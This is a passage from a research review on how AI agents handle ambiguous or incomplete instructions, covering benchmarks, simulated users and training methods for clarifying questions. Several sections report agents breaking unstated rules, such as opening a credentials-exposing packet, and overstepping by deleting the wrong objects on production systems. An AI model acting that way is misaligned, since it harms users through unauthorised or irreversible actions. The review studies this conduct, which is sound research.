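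To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version of the task. This assumes that the reply supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. Measured gains are smaller. For example, Opus 4.5 reached 70% on the outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas when it could ask, but had solved all of them with full instructions. The estimate also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. But it may be too low in one way, because agents might ask more often in a harness that gives them a tool for asking.

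Much of the blame for the figure of zero for missing constraints belongs to the instructions, not the agents. In one task, the agent had to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full version prohibits opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and says the packet exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition, calls the packet "the complete validation packet for this task", and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but it fails because the scoring still applies the original rule.

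The result therefore doesn't measure what happens when someone merely forgets to mention a rule. It does show that agents can finish the work while violating what the author wanted. They completed slightly more tasks without the rules than with them, so a completion score would miss the problem.

It is fairer to hold an agent responsible when the instruction or common practice gives some warning. In the ambiguous version of the meeting task, the agent had to decide whether it needed a profile and was told not to retrieve clearly secret material. However, the tool descriptions presented the profile and packet as part of the submission. A careful assistant might have asked for clarification, but across all tasks of this kind, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke a rule in more than half.

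Unstated rules are the hardest case for model-side disambiguation because the agent has no sign that anything is missing. Unlike a missing file name, which stops the work, a missing prohibition makes the work easier. Stating the rule, describing the tool honestly or locking the packet would deal with the problem more reliably than expecting the agent to ask.

AM-Bench also gives a reason not to choose an agent by its results on complete tasks alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average on the incomplete versions.

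### Vague targets and high stakes

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on requests much like "delete the old branch". Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 operations tasks based on documented incidents, known security flaws or the behaviour of real tools. One is deleting stale branches. The researchers varied the instruction along three axes:

- *Intent clarity* has four levels, from a fully stated action to one with little context about what the user wants.
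- *Target certainty* also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- *Blast radius*, the reach of a possible mistake, has two levels. The wording places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

Combining all the options gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 instructions in total. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all versions of a task. A program compares the state of the system before and after each run and records whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Ji and colleagues call either error an overstep.

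Across five combinations of model and harness, the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The abstract gives this range without saying that it excludes runs with no action. Among all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate among runs with an action but the highest among all runs, because it acted in 83% of its runs, compared with about 48% for the two Claude Haiku 4.5 configurations.

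Vague targets lowered performance the most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of actions were safe and correct. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, and 75.1% of actions affected the wrong object. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, reducing safe actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. As in the AmbigQA tests, a low score doesn't prove that the agent guessed unreasonably, but guessing at all was a mistake when the action was an irreversible deletion.

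Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but higher stakes barely changed what they did. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and the share of safe actions was also nearly the same. Under the asking inequality, agents should ask more when the possible loss is larger.

The test of stakes is weaker than the test of targets. It had only two levels, which differed only in wording, so an agent that inspected its surroundings found the same system in both cases. The agents also ran in a fully autonomous mode with confirmations turned off, which may have encouraged them to act. They used fairly small or old models, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

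Agents can adjust how many questions they ask when told how disruptive a question would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, was busy but available, or was a busy executive. It asked 266, 241 and 124 questions respectively on the same set of tasks. As it asked fewer questions, its improvement in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. But the first description also told the agent not to guess, and the last told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual error. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will follow a policy on interruptions, but not whether it can work one out from the situation.

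The harness also affects how often agents ask. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex offers the model an explicit way to ask, though they didn't test this separately. Haiku 4.5, by contrast, asked in about 40% of runs in both of its harnesses, and DeepSeek-V4 asked in under 2%. In AM-Bench, the ask rate averaged 26.6% in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A low ask rate may therefore call for changing the harness more than the model.

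### Simulated users and real replies

Most of the measured gains depend on a simulated user who knows the missing detail and gives it when asked. Tang and colleagues checked this assumption by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of their tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out 7% of the time.

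That difference mainly affects strategies in which an agent acts first and relies on the user to correct it. Answering first worked well in the test by Dutta and colleagues, where the simulated user reliably corrected wrong assumptions. If people often reply only that something is wrong, the agent still has to ask, but only after doing the work.

The finding applies less directly to the gains that Pu and colleagues and Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured, because their simulated users answered questions and didn't review finished work. In general, people who played the operator were slightly more forthcoming than the simulated operator, revealing an average of 1.36 facts per reply compared with 1.24.

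The effect on outcomes was also mixed. With the same agent and tasks, 32.9% of first plans were impossible to carry out when people played the operator, compared with 48.5% when the ordinary simulation did. After revisions, the order reversed, to 7.6% for people and 6.1% for the simulation, though that difference is small enough to be chance. This suggests that a simulated user can distort a score in either direction, so the points agents regained by asking questions in the other tests are better treated as rough estimates than as upper limits.

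The human sessions were artificial too. The participants had a list of the hidden facts and a check of each plan, so they knew more than many users would. They were also told to answer only questions about specific objects. Some may have thought this meant they shouldn't volunteer a correction, which would raise the 43%. But the simulated operator had the same rule and seldom withheld the fact. Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a better simulation, which withheld the fact in 48% of such replies. With this simulation, most first plans were still impossible to carry out when the agent had to ask, so the main result doesn't depend on an unusually helpful operator.

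Other comparisons reveal different errors. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), programmers read conversations between coding agents and simulations of themselves. Some found the simulation wordier or more formal than they were, or thought it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared people's and a simulated user's judgments of whether an assistant's last answer was satisfactory. The judgments matched in 72 of 89 conversations. People accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected. A test with this simulated user would therefore make some agents look worse than they are and reward further questions that people don't need.

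The model chosen to simulate the user can affect results even when it has all the right information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model to ask questions, using a simulated user's replies to calculate the reward. In eight ambiguous cases examined by hand, a simulated user with 7 billion parameters gave replies consistent with the intended meaning in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. The model trained with the smaller simulated user asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 86% for the model trained with the larger one, because good questions earned little reward when the replies were useless.

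## Experiments that change the instructions, examples or labels

Researchers have tried four ways to keep a model from guessing too often: writing fuller instructions, recording several correct answers to one question, judging a response by how the conversation turns out, and adding training cases in which the model should ask for clarification. Fuller instructions change only what the model reads when it runs, while the other three change what it learns.

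### Writing fuller instructions

Companies that build products on a language model usually write a standing prompt, or system message, for it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a travel adviser whose prompt includes instructions to be friendly, avoid handling bookings and clarify ambiguous preferences, but nothing about visas or the weather. A user who gets a poor answer to a single request can try again, whereas a gap in the standing prompt affects every conversation.

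To measure the effect of such gaps, the researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They took the requirements from published prompts, failures that GPT-4o predicted and mistakes that smaller models made, and kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. Scripts or language models checked the outputs against every requirement, and the language models' judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

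Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of cases, the models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. They did this most often for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and least often for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as giving weather warnings (22.9%). Many of the requirements developers write down seem unnecessary, at least for these models, which met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told.

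After an update, a model may stop meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state. The researchers ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. The paper's summary that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse refers to drops of more than 20 points, which were uncommon for both stated and unstated requirements.

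Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflict, such as making a description easy to skim and following other formatting rules. Others have no obvious conflict, but models seem to miss them when the list is long. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points.

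The loss from a crowded prompt (14 to 19 points) is smaller than the average loss from omission, so models usually follow a requirement better when it is part of a long list than when it is left out. The gain comes from choosing carefully what to state and how to state it, not from dropping requirements at random.

Yang and colleagues tried two automatic ways of doing this on the prompts with 19 requirements, using Llama 3.3 70B. Both relied on the separate checks for each requirement. One method reworded the prompt, which tended to group related requirements and put them in a more logical order. The other tried stating nine different combinations of requirements and kept the one with the highest average compliance across all 19, including those it left out. Rewording gained 5.8 points and selection gained 3.8. Selection also cut the length of the prompts by nearly half, mostly by dropping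 requirements the model met without being told. Two general-purpose optimisers that didn't use these checks gave inconsistent results.

Both methods added about 8 points on product descriptions but less than 1 on travel advice. The same checkers guided the changes and scored the final prompts, although on different examples, so part of the gain may reflect the checkers' quirks. Neither method can help with a requirement that nobody has listed, such as covering visas when the developer has never thought about them.

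### Recording several answers

Someone who completes an unclear question has to choose a reading. A dataset can instead keep the question unchanged and record an answer for each reading, as AmbigQA did with lists of short answers. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, argue that a list may not be enough, because people often ask an ambiguous question when they don't know why it has several answers. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" could refer to Charles X or Louis-Philippe, but a reader given only the two names wouldn't learn that a revolution came between their reigns. The answer in ASQA, which *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) reproduces, explains that Charles X reigned until 2 August, that the July Revolution led to his abdication, and that Louis-Philippe took the oath on 9 August.

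Annotators wrote such answers for 6,316 ambiguous questions, using AmbigQA's readings and related passages from Wikipedia. The answers averaged about 65 words. The researchers scored a model's answer automatically by giving it to a second model and measuring how well that model could use it to answer each precise version of the question.

ASQA also reports a check by hand of answers to 45 questions. The annotators' answers covered 94.3% of the readings, compared with 52.7% for people who had to find the readings themselves. The best model that wrote its own answers covered under 30%, but it dates from 2022 and is only of historical interest. The difference between the two groups of people matters more to dataset builders, because it suggests that writers need a list of the readings before they start. ASQA contains only ambiguous questions, so a model trained on it alone would see no cases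 in which one answer is enough.

Most question sets record a single answer, which can mistrain a model when other answers are also correct. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites a question about which country the mother of Prince Nikolaus Wilhelm of Nassau came from. The recorded answer is Germany, but she was a princess of Württemberg, which only later became part of Germany. If training rewards only the recorded answer, a model that correctly replies "Württemberg" gets no credit. Over many such questions, the model learns to give one answer and to prefer whichever one the annotator recorded.

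The researchers looked for missing answers automatically. Five search models each attempted 49,938 questions 16 times, for about four million attempts in total. When a model's answer differed from the official one, four commercial models checked whether the evidence the search model had found supported its answer, and the researchers kept the answer if at least three agreed that it did. People endorsed 96% of a sample of 100. The process added alternative answers to 19.0% of all the questions and to 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer.

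They then trained two models on the same questions, one with only the official answers and the other with the alternatives included. At 7 billion parameters, the average F1 score on four sets of multi-step questions was 44.4 for the first model and 48.4 for the second. On AmbigQA, the scores were 44.6 and 48.1.

Much of this gain probably came from reporting several candidates together. When the model trained on single answers had three attempts at the multi-step questions, it found 49.8% of the recorded answers, nearly as many as the other model found in one attempt (51.2%). It could already produce most of these answers but gave only one at a time. Some of the alternatives also differ only in detail. For a question about where someone died, the researchers accepted both "Constantinople" and the name of a palace in that city, and few people would need a clarifying question to choose between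 them.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a more general version of this training, which rewards a model for covering a set of valid answers. If the model may give at least as many answers as there are valid answers, its best strategy is to give every answer in the set.

### Judging a question by what follows

Labels can also take into account what a clarifying question leads to. In the experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi, the training questions came from Google searches, and annotators had recorded one or more answers to each. In the paper's main example, "football" could mean the American game or soccer. The researchers labelled the possible responses in four steps:

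1. A model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulated user replied several times, each time as someone who wanted a different one of the recorded answers.
3. A second model used each reply to answer the original question.
4. The clarifying question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer received a score in the same way, and it won any tie.

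Suppose three users each have a different recorded answer. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them. A clarifying question is preferred if it leads to the right answer for two of them, but if it helps only one, it ties with the direct answer, which is then preferred. The method therefore penalises a sensible question when the model can't use the reply. But it gives every recorded answer equal weight, however common each reading is.

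The table shows F1 scores on AmbigQA for three small models. "Labels on the question alone" came from an existing reward model, which judged each clarifying question without seeing what followed.

| How the model learned | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with labels on the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
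| Always asks, with labels on the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with labels on the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels on the outcome helped all three models, while labels on the question alone did little for Llama 3 and Gemma. Part of this advantage may come from the outcome labels' closer match to the test, since they came from checking answers to the same kind of question. The labels on the question came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million general comparisons.

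The best version asked about every question, which would annoy people. The version that could choose asked about 56% to 61% of the questions and beat direct answering by only 3 to 4 points. With Llama 2, its choices matched AmbigQA's ambiguous and clear labels 53.7% of the time, barely better than random choices (52.1%). It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% compared with 55.4%). It seems to have learned something about when a reply would help it, but little about which questions people find ambiguous.

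Always asking for clarification also raised Llama 2's score on clear questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, although these should have had nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still give useful hints that a real person who doesn't know the answer could not.

The model also has to learn to use the reply, which training examples that stop at the clarifying question don't teach. When Zhang, Knox and Choi merged their separate models for asking and answering into one, the score fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that once training has improved the decision to ask, answering after the clarification is the remaining bottleneck.

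### Building cases in which asking is right

Developers can teach a model more directly when to ask a question by training it on some instructions that call for one and others that don't. Qian, He and colleagues (2024) built one such dataset, IN3, in *Tell Me More!*. One of its tasks is "Locate the best yoga class in my city". The labels mark the task as vague and list two missing details: the city, at the highest of three importance levels, and what "best" means, at the middle level. They also include possible answers that the model can offer the user.

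GPT-4 generated the tasks from human-written examples and proposed the labels, which annotators then revised. The training set has 1,012 vague tasks and 249 clear ones. Two copies of GPT-4 then turned the tasks into conversations. One played the user, sometimes terse and sometimes talkative, and the other played an assistant with access to the labels. The assistant asked one question at a time and finished with a summary of what the user wanted. If the task was clear, the assistant judged it so and passed it on unchanged.

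The researchers trained Mistral 7B on these conversations and had people talk to the trained model. It correctly judged whether a task was vague or clear 85.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4 and 49.1% for an ordinary chat version of Mistral. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88.0%. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show that the trained model could tell vague tasks from clear ones.

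The trained model asked about 72.3% of the most important missing details, only slightly more than the ordinary Mistral (68.4%) and slightly less than GPT-4 (75.2%). Its questions were easier to answer than the ordinary Mistral's, because it asked about fewer details per turn (1.3 rather than 2.8) and suggested answers more often. The training may have improved how the model asks more than what it asks about.

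Later researchers still use the same test. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, reports that its agent asked on 85.6% of IN3's vague tasks and made the right decision on 83.95% of all tasks. If the test still had 95 vague tasks and 13 clear ones, these figures imply that the agent correctly refrained from asking on about 72% of the clear ones. That rate is much more useful than the overall accuracy, but it is based on just 13 tasks.

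Researchers often build newer training sets by removing details from complete instructions, so they know what is missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) splits a complete request into separate details, removes some, and rewrites the rest as a natural request. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model with simulated users of varying patience, so the training also covers how many questions a user will tolerate.

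In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) used existing shopping conversations. If someone in a room full of jackets asks "What size is that jacket?", an assistant has to find out which one they mean. The researchers calculated how many questions each case needed by repeatedly asking about the feature that best narrowed down the remaining objects, such as brand, price or position. Of 11,082 training cases, 7,405 needed no question and only 162 needed three. To add harder cases, they made 18,600 new ones by keeping the original conversation but changing which objects were possible and which one the user meant. They used these cases to train a model to imitate the calculated sequence of questions, and its accuracy on cases that needed several questions rose with the number of labelled examples.

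Anthropic uses a similar method for its commercial models. In a post about trustworthy agents, the company says it builds training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations and then reinforces the choice "to pause, rather than to assume". It also wants Claude to avoid pausing too often, but doesn't describe any matching scenarios in which Claude should go ahead.

Anthropic illustrates the effect with usage data showing that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But complex tasks probably raise more real doubts, so a model without this training might also check in more. Anthropic says that Claude's constitution, which also shapes its training, encourages similar behaviour. To separate these causes, the company would have to compare models that differ only in whether they trained on the ambiguous scenarios, and it has published no such comparison.

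### How many examples should be unclear

The proportion of unclear examples can matter as much as their quality. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Saparina and Lapata trained a model on two datasets to list the possible readings of a question and answer each one. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage of text, with 741 ambiguous training examples and 5,727 clear ones. Ambrosia contains requests for database queries, with 1,026 ambiguous examples and 2,380 clear ones. In the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for instance, the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers.

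The researchers repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, then compared training on this mix with training on the original. In the table, precision is the share of the model's answers that match a recorded answer.

| Dataset and training mix | Ambiguous questions with every reading covered | Precision on ambiguous questions | Precision on clear questions |
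|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, original | 15.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| Abg-CoQA, three to one | 61.0% | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia, original | 9.2% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Ambrosia, three to one | 74.1% | 77.5% | 74.7% |

With the original mix, the model mostly gave one answer, even on Ambrosia, where 30% of the examples were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clear examples are easier and produce a more consistent reward, so they dominate training. On Abg-CoQA, a model trained with clear examples discarded to reach the same ratio covered every reading almost as often (59.4%) as one trained with ambiguous examples repeated.

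The change lowered precision on clear questions by only 7 points on Ambrosia, but halved it on Abg-CoQA because the model kept finding extra readings in clear questions. Ambrosia uses database queries, whose results a program can compare exactly, and this may have made it easier for the model to learn which readings were valid. For a model that asks for clarification instead of listing answers, the equivalent error would be asking about questions that are already clear. The experiment tested only one ratio besides the original, so it doesn't show which ratio is best. The best ratio for training also may not match how often unclear requests occur in use.

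### Artificial gaps and real users

The main objection to these datasets is that people don't write the way the generators do. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that in one deployed system that searches documents before answering, real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. Having a language model help with the search improved coverage by 32.9 points on one synthetic set but by only 14.2 on real queries. Tests on the synthetic queries suggested that more than 90% of requests needed this help, but only 27.8% of the real ones did. By analogy, a team that used synthetic requests to judge how often clarifying questions are needed could end up with a model that asks far too often.

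A generator may also fail to produce the intended fault. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a language model wrote queries that were supposed to be ambiguous, but the earlier conversation often made their meaning clear, so the researchers had to review them by hand. Using trial runs, Pu and colleagues found that agents could infer what was missing from 35 of the 100 incomplete coding tasks the team selected. Without such checks, training would reward a model for asking questions it could already answer.

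Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested how closely their synthetic cases resembled the originals by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. It scored 0.59 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for two random halves of the original cases. This is only partly reassuring, because the classifier looked at sequences of words and the synthetic cases reused the original wording, which made a low score likely. The researchers addressed the concern about realism better by testing every model only on original cases. However, a script supplied the user's answers in those tests, and for 23% of the ambiguous training cases the researchers had to pick the intended object at random because the conversation never identified it.

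Human labels may not always be better. Zhang, Knox and Choi compared training on clarifying questions built from annotators' answers with training on questions built from a model's own guesses. The model's guesses gave slightly better results for all three models, and combining the two sources worked best. One possible reason is that a model can be unsure between answers that no annotator would confuse, so it needs training on those cases as well as on the ones people find unclear.

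A second objection is that if developers screen unclear items out of their training and test data, as OpenAI tried to do for the SWE-bench Verified test, the model's habit of guessing may not show until customers use the product. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) gives a related example from document search. Nearly half of the real queries needed live information or a refusal. Standard synthetic tests cover neither because their questions come from documents that contain the answers.

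Developers can answer this objection by keeping both the complete and incomplete versions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used GPT-5 to turn the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified into 1,500 less complete ones by leaving out different kinds of information. The original report can then supply the answers to the model's questions. This works only for details somebody wrote down, so Yang and colleagues also recommend looking for new requirements and monitoring the known ones after release, including those the prompt doesn't state.

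Labels also reflect their writers' assumptions. A model can learn to fill gaps in the usual way, but *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that this fails users whose intentions differ from the average. Majority labels make this worse because they discard minority interpretations before training starts. Zhang, Knox and Choi kept every annotator's answer and treated each distinct answer as coming from a separate user, so a good clarifying question could beat an answer that suited only the largest group.

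That protects only the readings somebody recorded. In IN3, annotators revised GPT-4's list of missing details according to their own views and decided how important each one was. For the yoga class, they listed the city and what "best" means. Someone who uses a wheelchair might care most about step-free access, and a model trained on those labels would have no example of asking about it.

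## Experiments that change how the model handles an unclear instruction

No dataset can list every detail that might matter to a user, so the model still has to handle unclear requests. The earliest experiments added a separate step to detect these requests, without changing the model itself. Later ones reward the model for asking useful questions. This requires labelled examples, so the quality of the dataset matters here too.

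### Detecting an unclear request

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) uses three prompts to handle ambiguous questions with a version of GPT-3. The first contains several sample questions, each marked as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. The next word should be "True" if the user's question is ambiguous, so the probability that the model gives to "True" is used as the measure of ambiguity. If it is high enough, a second prompt has the model write a clarifying question, and a third has it answer the original question using the user's reply.

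The researchers took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous copy of each by removing one detail. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second model, which could see the original question, played the user. A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the tested model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear. The researchers call 0.8 arbitrary, so the table also gives the scores without the penalty.

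| Method | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with an ordinary prompt | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Told to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always asks | 48.3 | 53.5 |
| CLAM | 54.4 | 54.8 |

A general instruction to ask for clarification had little effect because the model rarely followed it. Having the model decide separately whether a question was ambiguous worked much better, and the model asked few unnecessary questions. Judging by how CLAM's score changes with the size of the penalty for unnecessary questions, it asked needlessly on about 7% of the clear questions it answered correctly.

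However, these gaps were unusually easy to notice. A pronoun with nobody to refer to clearly shows that something is missing, and the sample questions in the prompt had similar gaps. Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA partly because its ambiguities are often subtle. When Su and Cardie later asked newer models to flag AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the models did little better than chance.

### Uncertainty about the meaning and ignorance of the answer

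Suppose a model answers "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" ten times, giving 4 November in five runs and 16 November in the other five. It may be switching between two readings of the question, the London premiere and the general release, or it may be using one reading and recalling the date unreliably. The answers vary in the same way in both cases, but a clarifying question would help only in the first.

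Zhang and Choi tried to measure only the uncertainty about meaning. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has four steps:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups, the measure of uncertainty in bits from the theory section, becomes the score.

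In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations, and in 80% of the simulated replies the user means awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. In another, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The trunk is the back of a car in 60% of the simulated replies and a chest or suitcase in 40%, which gives 0.97 bits. If the system could ask about only one of these requests, it would ask about the trunk, because the entropy is higher.

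If a system can ask clarifying questions about only 10% of requests, choosing those requests at random should yield about 10% of the improvement available from clarifying every request. Choosing them with the INTENT-SIM method yielded between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task. Zhang and Choi write that the method beat random selection at every limit they set on questions, but their results include exceptions. With the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on AmbigQA, for example, it yielded only 6% at the 10% limit.

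Separating the two kinds of uncertainty didn't always help either. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, INTENT-SIM and a simpler method that measured the spread of the model's answers each recovered 17% of the improvement at the same budget. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying requests that clarification would improve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also takes about twelve model calls to score each request, before the model answers it.

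The same experiments give a rough idea of how much the usual tests exaggerate the benefit of asking for clarification. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 points when every reading of an AmbigQA question counted equally. Zhang and Choi then weighted the readings by the answers the original annotators gave, assuming these reflect what people usually mean. The gain fell to 10.0 points, because GPT-3 was already answering the most common reading correctly much of the time.

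### Ambiguity that depends on the model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that a system deciding how to respond should consider what its own model can answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Asking the user which film they mean helps only if the model has learned both answers.

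They call the set of all correct answers *W* and the part of it that a particular model can produce *M*. The question has *world ambiguity* if *W* contains more than one answer and *model ambiguity* if *M* does. The size of *M* then determines the response:

- If *M* is empty, the model should say that it can't answer.
- If *M* contains one answer, the model should give it.
- If *M* contains two or more, the model should ask which reading the user means.

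Nobody can inspect *M* directly, so the researchers estimate it with a procedure called CircleClar. They prompt the model six times to list every plausible answer, then merge the lists. For each candidate answer, the model writes a more precise question that should have only that answer. The model then answers the precise question ten times, and the candidate stays on the list if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times.

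Suppose the merged list for the snake contains Holloway, Johansson and an actor who was in neither film. In ten tries each, the precise questions might lead back to Holloway nine times, to Johansson eight times and to the third name twice. CircleClar would drop the third name, keep the other two and ask about the film. This would take 6 + 3 + 30 = 39 calls to the model, plus more to decide which answers mean the same thing.

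The researchers tested four models on three sets of questions, and CircleClar recovered *M* most accurately in seven of the twelve combinations. It helped small models most, mainly by removing wrong answers. For GPT-5.5, the checking added almost nothing on a corrected version of AmbigQA, where the full procedure had an F1 score of 68.9, compared with 68.5 when the model listed the answers once. On clear questions, GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set 84% of the time with CircleClar and 86% of the time when the researchers drew 50 answers and merged them.

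Most earlier detection methods, including INTENT-SIM, were close to chance at identifying model ambiguity. The comparison is somewhat biased in CircleClar's favour, because the researchers determined what each model could answer with much the same test that CircleClar uses, but with a stricter threshold of 90%.

The three-way rule has a more basic problem. A model that has learned only the 2016 cast will answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film will get the wrong name with no warning. This can happen even if the model has learned that there are two films, because *M*, as Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer. In such a case the model should at least say which film its answer refers to. The rule would be safer if it counted recognised readings separately from answerable ones.

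The experiment also required correcting the data. AmbigQA labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous because its annotators split it into a "when" question and a "where" question. The researchers excluded cases like this and built a corrected set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. CircleClar's advantage was clearest on this set. Some apparent failures to detect ambiguity in earlier studies may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

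### Setting a threshold for asking

To decide when to ask for clarification, an agent needs a threshold as well as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that has an agent rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. In the prompt, 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The agent must ask if the rating reaches a threshold θ, which the designer chooses. But in practice a language model's 0.5 has no fixed meaning, so the designer can't tell in advance how many wrong guesses a given θ will allow.

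*Conformal prediction*, a statistical technique for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a known error rate, gives a way to choose. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In its simplest form, the technique needs a calibration set, which is a collection of *n* past instructions with the correct action labelled. The model gives a probability to each possible action, and the score for each past instruction is

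*s* = 1 − (probability given to the correct action)

A high score means the model gave the correct action a low probability. If the designer will accept an error rate of ε, the threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new instruction, the system keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If one action remains, the system takes it, and if several remain, it asks for clarification.

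To apply the same arithmetic to the three branches, suppose there are 19 past instructions and the designer accepts a 10% error rate. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the assistant keeps every branch with a probability of at least 0.25. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two branches remain, so the assistant asks the programmer to choose between them. With 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, only one remains, and the assistant goes ahead. If the designer accepts only a 5% error rate, *k* rises to 19 and the threshold becomes the largest score. If that score is 0.92, the assistant keeps every branch with a probability of at least 0.08. Two branches then remain in the second case, so it has to ask there too.

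The set of remaining actions is guaranteed to contain the correct one in at least 1 − ε of cases. This guarantee holds on average for new instructions that resemble the calibration set, not for any particular instruction. A system with a 10% error rate could make most of its errors on the few instructions where mistakes are serious. The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right help when asked. In the robot experiments it didn't cover faults in vision or movement, so a robot could choose the correct action and still pick up the wrong object.

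The robots achieved the success rates that users specified while needing 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. This shows that a principled threshold can reduce unnecessary questions. It doesn't replace the asking inequality, because the calculation leaves out the harm done by a mistake and the inconvenience of a question. The designer has to account for both when choosing ε. The method also needs labelled examples from the place where the system will work, and a new calibration set for each new kind of task.

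### Rewarding questions for what follows

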